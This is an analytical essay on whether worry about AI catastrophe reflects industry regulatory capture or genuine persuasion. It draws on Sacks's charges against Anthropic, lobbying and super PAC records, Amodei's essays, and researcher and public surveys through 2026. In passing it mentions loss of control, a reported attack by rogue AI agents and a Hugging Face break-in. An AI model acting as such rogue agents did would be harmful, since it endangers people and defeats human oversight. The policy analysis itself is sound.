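In May 2025, David Sacks called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but said Anthropic was exaggerating them beyond the evidence and must have an agenda. Freedom Bunker (2026), a site hostile to Anthropic, collects his statements from the next 18 months, in which he explains what he thinks the agenda is.

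Sacks expects any testing before release to create a queue. He calls the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait for licences, and says the agencies that approve aircraft and drugs take years. A rich company can wait, but a start-up may run out of money. He also thinks Anthropic's most dangerous competitors are open models, many of them Chinese. In July 2026 some people in Washington wanted to treat those models as the product of stolen technology. Sacks said this would put a dagger through the heart of American open-source AI, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) gives his examples, Thinking Machines and Cursor, two American companies that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

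Sacks made his most specific charge in October 2026, when he said that an "Anthropic-written" safety bill was circulating in Congress, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill would regulate any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. Sacks put today's leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

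By a rough calculation, the draft bill's threshold would cover an open model that was already two years old. Engineers estimate the operations needed for training by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) it learns from, and then by six. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released for anyone to download in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵, operations. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* quotes Sacks as adding that a start-up that merely adapted such a model would presumably have to obey every rule in the bill.

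A fixed compute threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, training a model at the threshold would cost a tenth as much after about six and a half years.

Others had made the general argument before Sacks. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open models. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, thought that sincere believers might be helping big companies by accident, according to TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*. The suspicion is also common among people with little sympathy for Sacks. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design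 it. On the right, Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects to the word "capture" because he thinks big companies created the rules and so already control them.

KIOS's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that Sacks and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI while he advised the president. Sacks replies that he sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of other holdings and that the job has cost him money.

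### The contrast with tobacco

Kayser-Bril's argument about distraction starts from how strangely AI companies behave. Their executives are the first to advertise the risk of a catastrophe from their own products. Even the nuclear industry, Kayser-Bril notes, has always played down the risk of one at its reactors. Other industries copied the tobacco companies' call for more research, and technology companies still use it when it suits them. In a March 2026 trial over whether Meta and YouTube had designed addictive products, the companies' experts said that the evidence was too weak.

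Kayser-Bril argues that the executives' warning makes present harm look minor and lets them claim that only the people who built these systems can control them. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. Von der Leyen, who repeated the executives' warning in a 2023 speech, later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril also says that Musk had used the same trick in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary train in a tube, to stop California from building a high-speed rail line.

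The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. If executives in tobacco, nuclear power and other industries all thought denying danger was in their interest, then self-interest is a less likely reason for AI executives to proclaim it. Kayser-Bril needs to explain why AI is different. One plausible reason is that people can sue over harm they have already suffered, as smokers with cancer could, but not over a future extinction, so talking about extinction is legally much safer than admitting to discrimination or fraud.

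His other evidence is weaker. ChatGPT came out between the 2021 documents and the 2023 speeches, and would have changed what politicians worried about regardless of what the executives said. California began building its railway in 2015 despite the hyperloop proposal. Experiments have not found that warnings of extinction make ordinary readers care less about present harm, though politicians might react differently.

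### What the companies did about actual bills

Sacks's argument implies that the leading companies would lobby for strict rules, and Kayser-Bril's implies that they would lobby against them.

| Year | Measure | Companies, executives and investors for | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Treating general-purpose AI as high-risk under the EU's AI Act | | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft |
| 2024 | California's SB 1047, on safety plans and liability | Musk; Anthropic, with reservations | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
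| 2025 | California's SB 53, on transparency | Anthropic | Technology trade groups |
| 2025 | Overriding state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic |
| 2026 | Illinois bill limiting liability for disasters | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| 2026 | Industry-funded national regulator | Hassabis, Altman | Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk |

OpenAI's conduct in Europe fits Kayser-Bril's account best. In a paper sent to European officials in September 2022, which Time published the following June, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its main model, was "not a high-risk system" in itself. The Parliament's version of the AI Act dropped the idea that all general-purpose AI was inherently high-risk. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license powerful models, under a law that nobody had yet written. Eight days later he resisted the AI Act, which was about to pass, by saying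 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, though he soon took that back.

In Europe, however, worry about extreme risks added to regulation and did not simply distract from present harms. The final Act kept its rules on present harms, such as discrimination in hiring, and gained binding duties for the most powerful models, which it identifies partly by the same 10²⁵ threshold that Sacks objects to. In late 2023, the French start-up Mistral and the governments of France, Germany and Italy applied some of the heaviest pressure to weaken those duties, on grounds of competitiveness.

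SB 1047 was the first serious attempt in the United States to impose binding safety rules on advanced AI. The bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over a catastrophe. Google, OpenAI and Meta all strongly opposed the bill, Obsolete reports, while more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter in favour. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

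Anthropic changed its position during the debate. In July 2024 it told Wiener that it would support the bill only if he amended it, and asked him to remove the state's power to penalise a company before any harm had occurred. He accepted many of its requests, and in August Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic was an incumbent softening a law that it would have to obey, much as Yandle's bootleggers would, but a company that shared Wiener's aims and thought his draft clumsy would have done the same.

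Opposition to SB 1047 is strong evidence against the idea that the big AI companies jointly used fear to obtain rules that would protect them. The bill was a chance to get such rules, and most of the companies tried to kill it. Later lobbying is further evidence against the idea. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments, spent months pressing the federal government to override state AI laws, according to KIOS. In April 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill to shield developers from liability for disasters that killed at least 100 people, provided the developers had published safety reports and had not been reckless. Anthropic opposed the bill.

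So Sacks's theory needs to be about Anthropic alone. Anthropic replies that the laws it supports exempt small developers. This is true of SB 53, the weaker law that California passed in 2025 with Anthropic's endorsement. Its main duties apply only to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with less revenue is exempt from those duties even if cheaper computing lets it pass the training threshold.

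An exemption for small companies does not solve every problem. A start-up that hopes to catch up with Anthropic will eventually outgrow the exemption, and its investors may hold back because they expect the added costs. Open models are a harder problem. A company that runs its model on its own computers can monitor users and switch the model off, but a developer who has published a model can do neither. A duty to keep control would therefore be a much greater burden on open developers of any size. Regulators may have good safety reasons to impose it, but it would still benefit Anthropic, which keeps its best models closed.

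The draft bill's unclear origin limits its value as evidence about Anthropic's motives. Sacks claimed that Anthropic wrote it, and he also conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable for the largest companies. Two days after the report of his post, Wilkins (2026) made nearly the opposite complaint in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*. He wrote that Anthropic was offering politicians a scheme that left AI companies wide discretion and let the government shut down a model only if it was likely to kill more than 50 people. If both men were describing the same draft, it would cover many companies but demand little of the big ones, which is what an incumbent would want.

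The proposal for an industry-funded regulator divided the companies differently. Hassabis made it in an essay in summer 2026, using the body that oversees American stockbrokers as a model. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that Altman and Musk praised the idea. But the Hindustan Times reports that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk each raised concerns with Trump, and the plan stalled. They asked who would choose the regulator's members, and feared that it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three men either took seriously the risk that companies would capture the regulator or found it a useful argument. Their intervention also shows that powerful sponsors were opposing AI safety rules at least as effectively as others were promoting such rules.

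The White House instead got a voluntary agreement, a 308-word accord that Trump announced on 29 September beside executives including Amodei, Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg. He called it "tremendous self-regulation". The same executives had given $227 million to Trump's super PAC and pet projects, according to a count by the watchdog Public Citizen cited in The New Republic. No court can enforce the agreement, so it places little burden on large companies, and they can cite it whenever somebody proposes a law. This is the best recent support for Kayser-Bril's view, because the industry's warnings had reached the president by then and led only to a voluntary promise.

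The lobbying as a whole fits the uptake account better than the invention account. Most companies accepted the idea of catastrophic risk in general terms but fought the rules that would have followed from it. Their public statements probably still helped the idea spread. When the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement in 2023, they made it much harder for politicians to dismiss the subject as science fiction, whatever their reasons for signing.

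### Election money on both sides

In August 2025, investors and executives who wanted light regulation launched a network of super PACs called Leading the Future. A rival network, Public First, followed within months to support candidates who wanted stricter rules.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A light national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
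| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25M each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna, $25M | Amodei, $1M |
| Spending in the 2026 midterms | At least $54M | Over $63M, by its own count |
| Primary campaign of Alex Bores | $8.1M against him | About $15M for him |
| Winners among its candidates for Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The spending totals and the numbers of winners come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites an independent tracker that found only $79 million of AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races. The networks' own totals may include state campaigns and other costs.

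Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that the money was not used on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports this condition and Amodei's personal gift. The condition is weaker than it appears, because a group that receives money for one purpose can spend more of its other money on campaigns. Leading the Future, which is hardly more open, routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

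The largest fight was over Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In June he lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". OpenAI's employees objected so strongly to the campaign against Bores that Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million.

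Both networks then largely withdrew from competitive races. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, so its record of 41 winners is a poor measure of its influence on voters. Two super PACs linked to it made its biggest gamble on a competitive race, spending $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

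Election spending may influence legislators more than voters. Supporting a candidate who is sure to win can help donors get a hearing afterwards, and blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one. But influence over legislators is also uncertain. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

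These campaigns can't explain why AI safety ideas spread, because the ideas had reached heads of government more than two years before either network existed. They also can't explain most of the anger at AI companies in 2026. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in several states winning on unease about data centres, and a voter can dislike a data centre without believing that AI will kill anyone. The article also reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave a total of $116 million, mainly to Republicans. If money alone decided what people believe about AI, donors like these should have been able to slow the spread of alarm.

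Greg Brockman's gifts are hard to reconcile with the view that OpenAI promotes fear to obtain regulation. Brockman, the company's president, paid for a campaign against a safety law's author while its chief executive was warning of the dangers of AI. Anthropic's support for candidates like Bores is harder to interpret, because the company might believe its own warnings or might want rules its rivals couldn't afford to follow.

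### Amodei's essays and the broken promise

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that pausing would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on.

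Anthropic had won years of goodwill with this promise and gave it up when keeping it might have become expensive. That supports the view that its safety talk is mainly for show. But its explanation is the one Krueger gives for the whole industry, and someone who believed that explanation would want a law that stopped every company at once. At first Anthropic did not ask for such a law. In January 2026 Amodei was still saying that transparency rules were the right place to start, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

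Amodei's September essay went further, but Anthropic again committed to little, promising on its own only to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Slowing down would depend on the other companies and on governments. Amodei wrote that a coordinated plan would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In most industries, an agreement among the leading firms to hold back would be an illegal cartel, and the firm in front would gain most from it. But someone who sincerely wanted rivals to agree would also have to promise that none of them would lose by it.

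In November Anthropic announced a more definite sacrifice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a law and said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay, if real, is better evidence of sincerity than any essay, but it is hard for outsiders to check. Amodei also described the company's voluntary steps as experiments. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a more advanced new model to help build later ones, but he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

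Critics have seen a selfish motive behind the essays both when Anthropic was ahead in the race and when it was losing its lead. In September Karpf noted that the company was winning. By the end of November Google had released four Gemini 4 models in six weeks, and OhmyNews suggested that Amodei wanted to slow everyone down because a rival was catching up. It added that Anthropic had released new models since his first call for restraint. Either motive is possible, but an explanation that fits both situations equally well is hard to test.

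Most details of Amodei's proposal are evidence against regulatory capture. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would apply only to the companies building the most advanced models. Regulators could block the release and even the training of those models. States could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for the harm they caused. A company looking for protection would more likely ask for a single national law and a shield against lawsuits, which is roughly what Leading the Future and OpenAI have sought.

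People who fear AI more than Amodei does were not satisfied. Representative Casar replied that "Laws are better" than blog posts and repeated his call for a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz credited Amodei with opposing a broad override of state laws but objected that Anthropic was still racing towards superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, had the opposite worry, that regulation would let companies with large legal teams write the rules and "close the club behind them".

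Sacks compared the essay with the draft bill and asked whether Amodei knew what his own lobbyists were doing. The question is fair because a principle in an essay places no burden on Anthropic until Congress makes it law, and the company's lobbyists can still ask for a lower threshold or a weaker regulator while the bill is being written.

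## Surveys and experiments: what researchers and the public believe, and what changes their minds

Chief executives and investors have a financial stake in what people believe about AI. Most researchers who publish on AI don't run companies or fund election campaigns, so their opinions are better evidence of how persuasive the arguments are on their own. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has surveyed them about the dangers of AI four times since 2016.

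### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts sends its survey to every author it can reach from a set of leading machine-learning conferences and, since 2023, one journal. In 2016 it asked them how likely an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was, giving human extinction as an example. The median answer was already 5%, as Grace recalls on worldspiritsockpuppet. From 2022 it also asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

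| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of catastrophe | Even chance of machines beating humans at every task by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% on the general question | 2042 |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. AI Impacts published the answers in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, before the Hugging Face break-in, so they cannot show how researchers reacted to it.

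AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that its questions have hardly changed, so results from different years can be compared. Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. In between, donors had multiplied their grants for AI safety and OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The new models led researchers in 2023 to expect machines better than humans at everything 12 years sooner than they had in 2022. But neither the money nor the models visibly changed how dangerous the typical researcher thought AI was.

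The large grants cannot explain a level of worry that existed before them. An earlier survey suggests that warnings from famous people such as Musk and Hawking, who had spoken out by 2015, may not explain it either. Around the start of 2013, before *Superintelligence* came out, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put a similar question to the hundred most-cited AI authors. The 29 who replied gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%. The sample was tiny and Bostrom was not a neutral surveyor, but the result is close to what AI Impacts found later.

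The doubling of the median in 2024, from 5% to 10%, exaggerates the change in respondents' answers. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half the respondents say 10% or more. In December 2024, 51% did so across three versions of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) put the share in 2023 between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording. The mean answer to the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The response rate also fell, so part of the rise may reflect a change in who replied.

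Few of these researchers think disaster is the most likely outcome. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The exact figures deserve little weight. In 2023, researchers who estimated the risk from "human inability to control" AI gave a median of 10%, while others who estimated the risk from AI advances in general gave 5%. The first risk is part of the second, so it cannot be larger. AI Impacts had randomly assigned the wordings to different people, so the medians were inconsistent even though no individual gave contradictory answers. The forecasts of progress have a similar problem. In 2024, the date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the date by which every occupation could be automated was 2098.

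Ezra Karger and colleagues found a much larger wording effect in 2023. They gave some people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then asked them to state the risk of extinction as "1 in" some number. Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that someone who meant one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a fair point about the median, but the experiment shows that many people have no settled probability in mind until they are asked for one.

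### Who answered, and who paid

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts frames its questions about extinction, and to the survey's links with effective altruism. The Future of Life Institute did support AI Impacts before its first survey, and Open Philanthropy has funded it since. Grace says that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders, and that much of it goes to respondents. In one year AI Impacts paid about 2,000 people $50 each to get answers from researchers who would otherwise have ignored the email.

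Her defence makes deliberate distortion unlikely, but donors could still have influenced which questions researchers asked. A few rich people care about extinction, so surveys about it are easy to fund. Researchers who study AI's effect on wages or privacy may find it harder to get money.

A more serious worry is that people who fear AI may be more likely to respond. AI Impacts' invitation says only that the survey is about the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so few people can have quit when they saw the word "extinction".

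Only 10.3% of respondents said that the effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest. Professional AI safety researchers would nearly all be in that group. Even if everyone in that group had given the highest answers in the survey, removing them would move the median to about the original 45th percentile, which was also 5% by AI Impacts' figures. Researchers who had thought about the subject little or not at all also gave a median of 5%.

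This is the best available evidence that AI safety donors' money did not produce the headline result, since people who can't remember thinking about a subject are unlikely to have a grant to study it. But it also fits the merit account poorly, because an argument cannot have convinced someone who has never considered it. These researchers may have been expressing general caution about a powerful technology, or an idea they had picked up from films. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. That supports the merit account a little, because the worry survives reflection, although worried people also have more reason to reflect.

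The researchers who didn't reply to the survey email could still hold different views from those who did. In 2023, women were less likely to reply than men and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, but they gave higher risk estimates. If everyone had replied, the results might therefore have shown researchers to be either more or less worried.

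AI Impacts' surveys probably underrepresent staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds researchers to survey. We know about their views mostly from interviews. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics among them were more doubtful than the company researchers that progress would become explosive. Company staff may know more about the latest systems, but their careers and shares also depend on rapid progress.

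### Surveys with other backers

A survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, part of a publicly funded British project, gives a very different impression. Asked an open question about their main concern, only 3% of respondents named existential risk. Grace calls the survey's methods weaker than hers in most important ways. She is criticising a rival, but the 4% response rate is a real weakness.

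The two surveys had different backers and their headlines differed, but both found that researchers rank other problems above the risk of AI ruining humanity. A researcher can believe that AI has a 10% chance of ruining humanity and still worry more about false information, which they see every day. Most of AI Impacts' own respondents ranked the dangers that way. In 2024, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading falsehoods such as deepfakes, while 46% had the same level of concern about powerful AI with badly set goals.

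Other evidence from outside AI Impacts is patchy. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who work on language. Of 327 respondents, 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. One of the organisers, Samuel Bowman, later joined Anthropic, so even this survey was fairly close to the AI safety world.

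News outlets have no stake in AI safety grants, but their surveys are small. The website Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30.4% thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. Nearly half expected AI's long-term effect to be good. The Swedish daily Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the chance at 60–80%. Others called the evidence very weak, and some refused to guess.

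Larger expert panels often assess harms milder than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030. Their definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, which a single large hurricane can cause. The answers are alarming, but someone could accept them all without believing that humans will lose control of AI.

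Researchers without obvious ties to AI safety donors therefore seem to accept a modest version of the ideas fairly often, namely that the danger is real enough to justify more work. Among AI Impacts' 2024 respondents, 72% wanted more safety research, but they disagreed about whether to slow down, with 34% preferring faster progress, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Few researchers treat extinction as their first concern, unlike the movement's most committed members. The ideas' merits may explain why researchers accept the modest version, but most of the field does not yet accept the stronger one.

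### Public worry before 2023

Many ordinary Americans were worried about AI before the leading companies warned them. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, 44% were very or somewhat worried that artificially intelligent machines could one day threaten the existence of the human race. In January 2023, 55% were. The second poll took place two months after ChatGPT's release but before the open letter calling for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google and the chief executives' statement on extinction.

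So the warnings of 2023 did not create the public's fear. Famous people had some influence on the 2015 figure, because Musk and Hawking had made headlines a few months earlier. Hollywood had also been telling stories about murderous machines for decades. But grants for AI safety were tiny then, and politicians had said almost nothing about it. This counts against the invention account, and against any version of the amplification account in which donors first had to teach the public to be afraid.

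The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans a broader question, whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in late 2022 and 52% in August 2023. Pew took the late 2022 poll about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the rise by August could reflect the public's growing experience of chatbots as well as the elite warnings of 2023. The share then stayed at about half for two years, even though Coefficient Giving greatly increased its grants for AI safety during that time.

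By October 2025, before the incidents of 2026, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in the same poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The belief does not seem to have stopped many people from using chatbots.

The belief may also be rather loose. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, asked the public and experts how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the public's estimate as 35% and the median expert's as 62%. It is hard to see how most people could expect AI to destroy humanity while thinking that a far smaller disaster will probably not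 happen within 24 years. The two polls questioned different people, but the simplest explanation is that people who tell a pollster AI will "likely" destroy humanity are expressing unease more than making a forecast.

### What changed in September 2026

Pollsters soon measured opinion after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The London firm Public First (not the super PAC network of the same name) polled 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September, asking them to choose among several levels of risk. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

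These numbers are weak evidence of a surge after the resignation, because the wording differs from poll to poll and 53% had given an even blunter answer the previous October. Answers to repeated questions changed much less. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, although the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation happened in between. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 people that ended on 20 September found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If the August sample was about as large, sampling error alone could produce a difference of almost four points.

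These questions are about AI's overall effect, so the answers might not show a rise in the fear of extinction alone. Still, attention clearly rose faster than agreement. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. David Shor's polling showed AI's importance to voters jumping after the resignation but, according to thezvi, only to about the level of crime.

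A politician responds to what voters care about as well as what they believe. Someone who agrees that AI could end the world but votes on the price of food puts no pressure on Congress over AI. The summer's events seem to have made an existing belief matter more politically, which fits the events account, but they do less to explain why so many people already held that belief.

Even after a widely reported attack by rogue agents, more people were concerned about humans using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents, by 52% to 33% in a Quinnipiac poll. People with either concern can make the same demands. In the same poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

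Advocacy groups publish similar figures. A survey by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found 83% in favour of regulating or slowing AI, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. This figure would be suspect on its own, but universities and news organisations have now also found large majorities for safety rules.

### Zaller and the influence of elites

The political scientist John Zaller's account of public opinion suggests how money could influence it without reaching most of the public directly. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), he argued that people get most of their political views from elites, by which he meant politicians, officials, journalists, experts and activists. People who follow politics closely hear more of what elites say, but they are also better at telling which messages come from their own side, and they resist the others.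 People answer pollsters based on whatever considerations come to mind rather than a fixed opinion, so recent news strongly affects their answers.

In Zaller's model, people change their opinion by receiving a message and then accepting it, so the chance of persuasion is the chance of receiving the message multiplied by the chance of accepting it. Here are invented figures for a message that a voter's own party opposes.

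| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving the message | Chance of accepting it | Chance of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

People who pay moderate attention to politics change their minds most, because they hear the message but don't know that their side rejects it. When elites agree, though, nobody has a partisan reason to resist, and the most attentive people adopt the shared view first, but when elites divide along party lines, attentive people do too. Zaller's example is American opinion on the Vietnam War. Attentive people of all kinds tended to support the war at first and later split over it as their leaders did.

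Public opinion on climate change followed a similar course. In the late 1990s Republicans and Democrats held fairly similar views. Party leaders then disagreed openly for years, and in 2022 Pew found that 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called climate change a major threat to the country.

Mass opinion on AI does not seem to have followed party leaders in the same way. Trump dismissed the danger, yet in the Politico poll 61% of his voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 72% of Kamala Harris's, and 17% of each group expected near-certain destruction. The gap was slightly wider on policy, with 44% of Trump's voters and 58% of Harris's favouring a pause. Trump made his best-known remarks midway through that poll, so they can have had little effect on it. But YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS on 16–18 September, after those remarks, and CBS News' *Will AI harm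 humans?* (2026) reports that views did not closely follow partisanship.

This does not refute Zaller. Elites have divided on AI within the parties as well as between them, so Republicans who listened to Steve Bannon heard the opposite of what those who listened to Trump heard. Differences in opinion between the parties can also take years to appear. A proper test would track attentive and inattentive Republicans over time. If Zaller is right and Trump keeps calling the danger a hoax, the attentive ones will become less worried first. If they stay worried, events or arguments are probably reaching them through channels that party leaders don't control.

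Distrust of AI companies is another problem for the simple explanation that people follow elite cues. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. People who agree with those leaders' warnings may be following someone else, such as Hinton or a journalist, or may think that even a dishonest company would not say such things about itself without a reason.

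To the extent that Zaller is right, worried voters have mostly adopted the judgment of people who seemed to know more, so polls cannot show whether AI safety ideas have merit in the sense used here. The important question is then what persuaded the people those voters followed, and experiments on informed people provide more direct evidence on that.

### Four months of argument

The best-known experiment is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Karger, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues recruited 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war and disease, and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, moved to mixed teams, and finally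 read another team's arguments. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

After months of discussion, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The discussion had done little to narrow the gap between the groups. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Ties to the movement might have made the experts more worried, or people who were already worried might have sought out the movement.

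The institute then tried a smaller and more intensive experiment. In spring 2023, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read one another's reasons, talked to experts and searched for the source of their disagreement. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times at the start.

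The gap between the two groups survived eight weeks of hearing each other's case, so ignorance of that case cannot explain it. The groups were closer about the distant future. Both thought AI had a substantial chance of producing extremely bad results over the next thousand years, with medians of about 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. They disagreed mainly about how fast AI would develop and how well people would respond. The sceptics expected slower change and thought an extraordinary claim needed stronger evidence.

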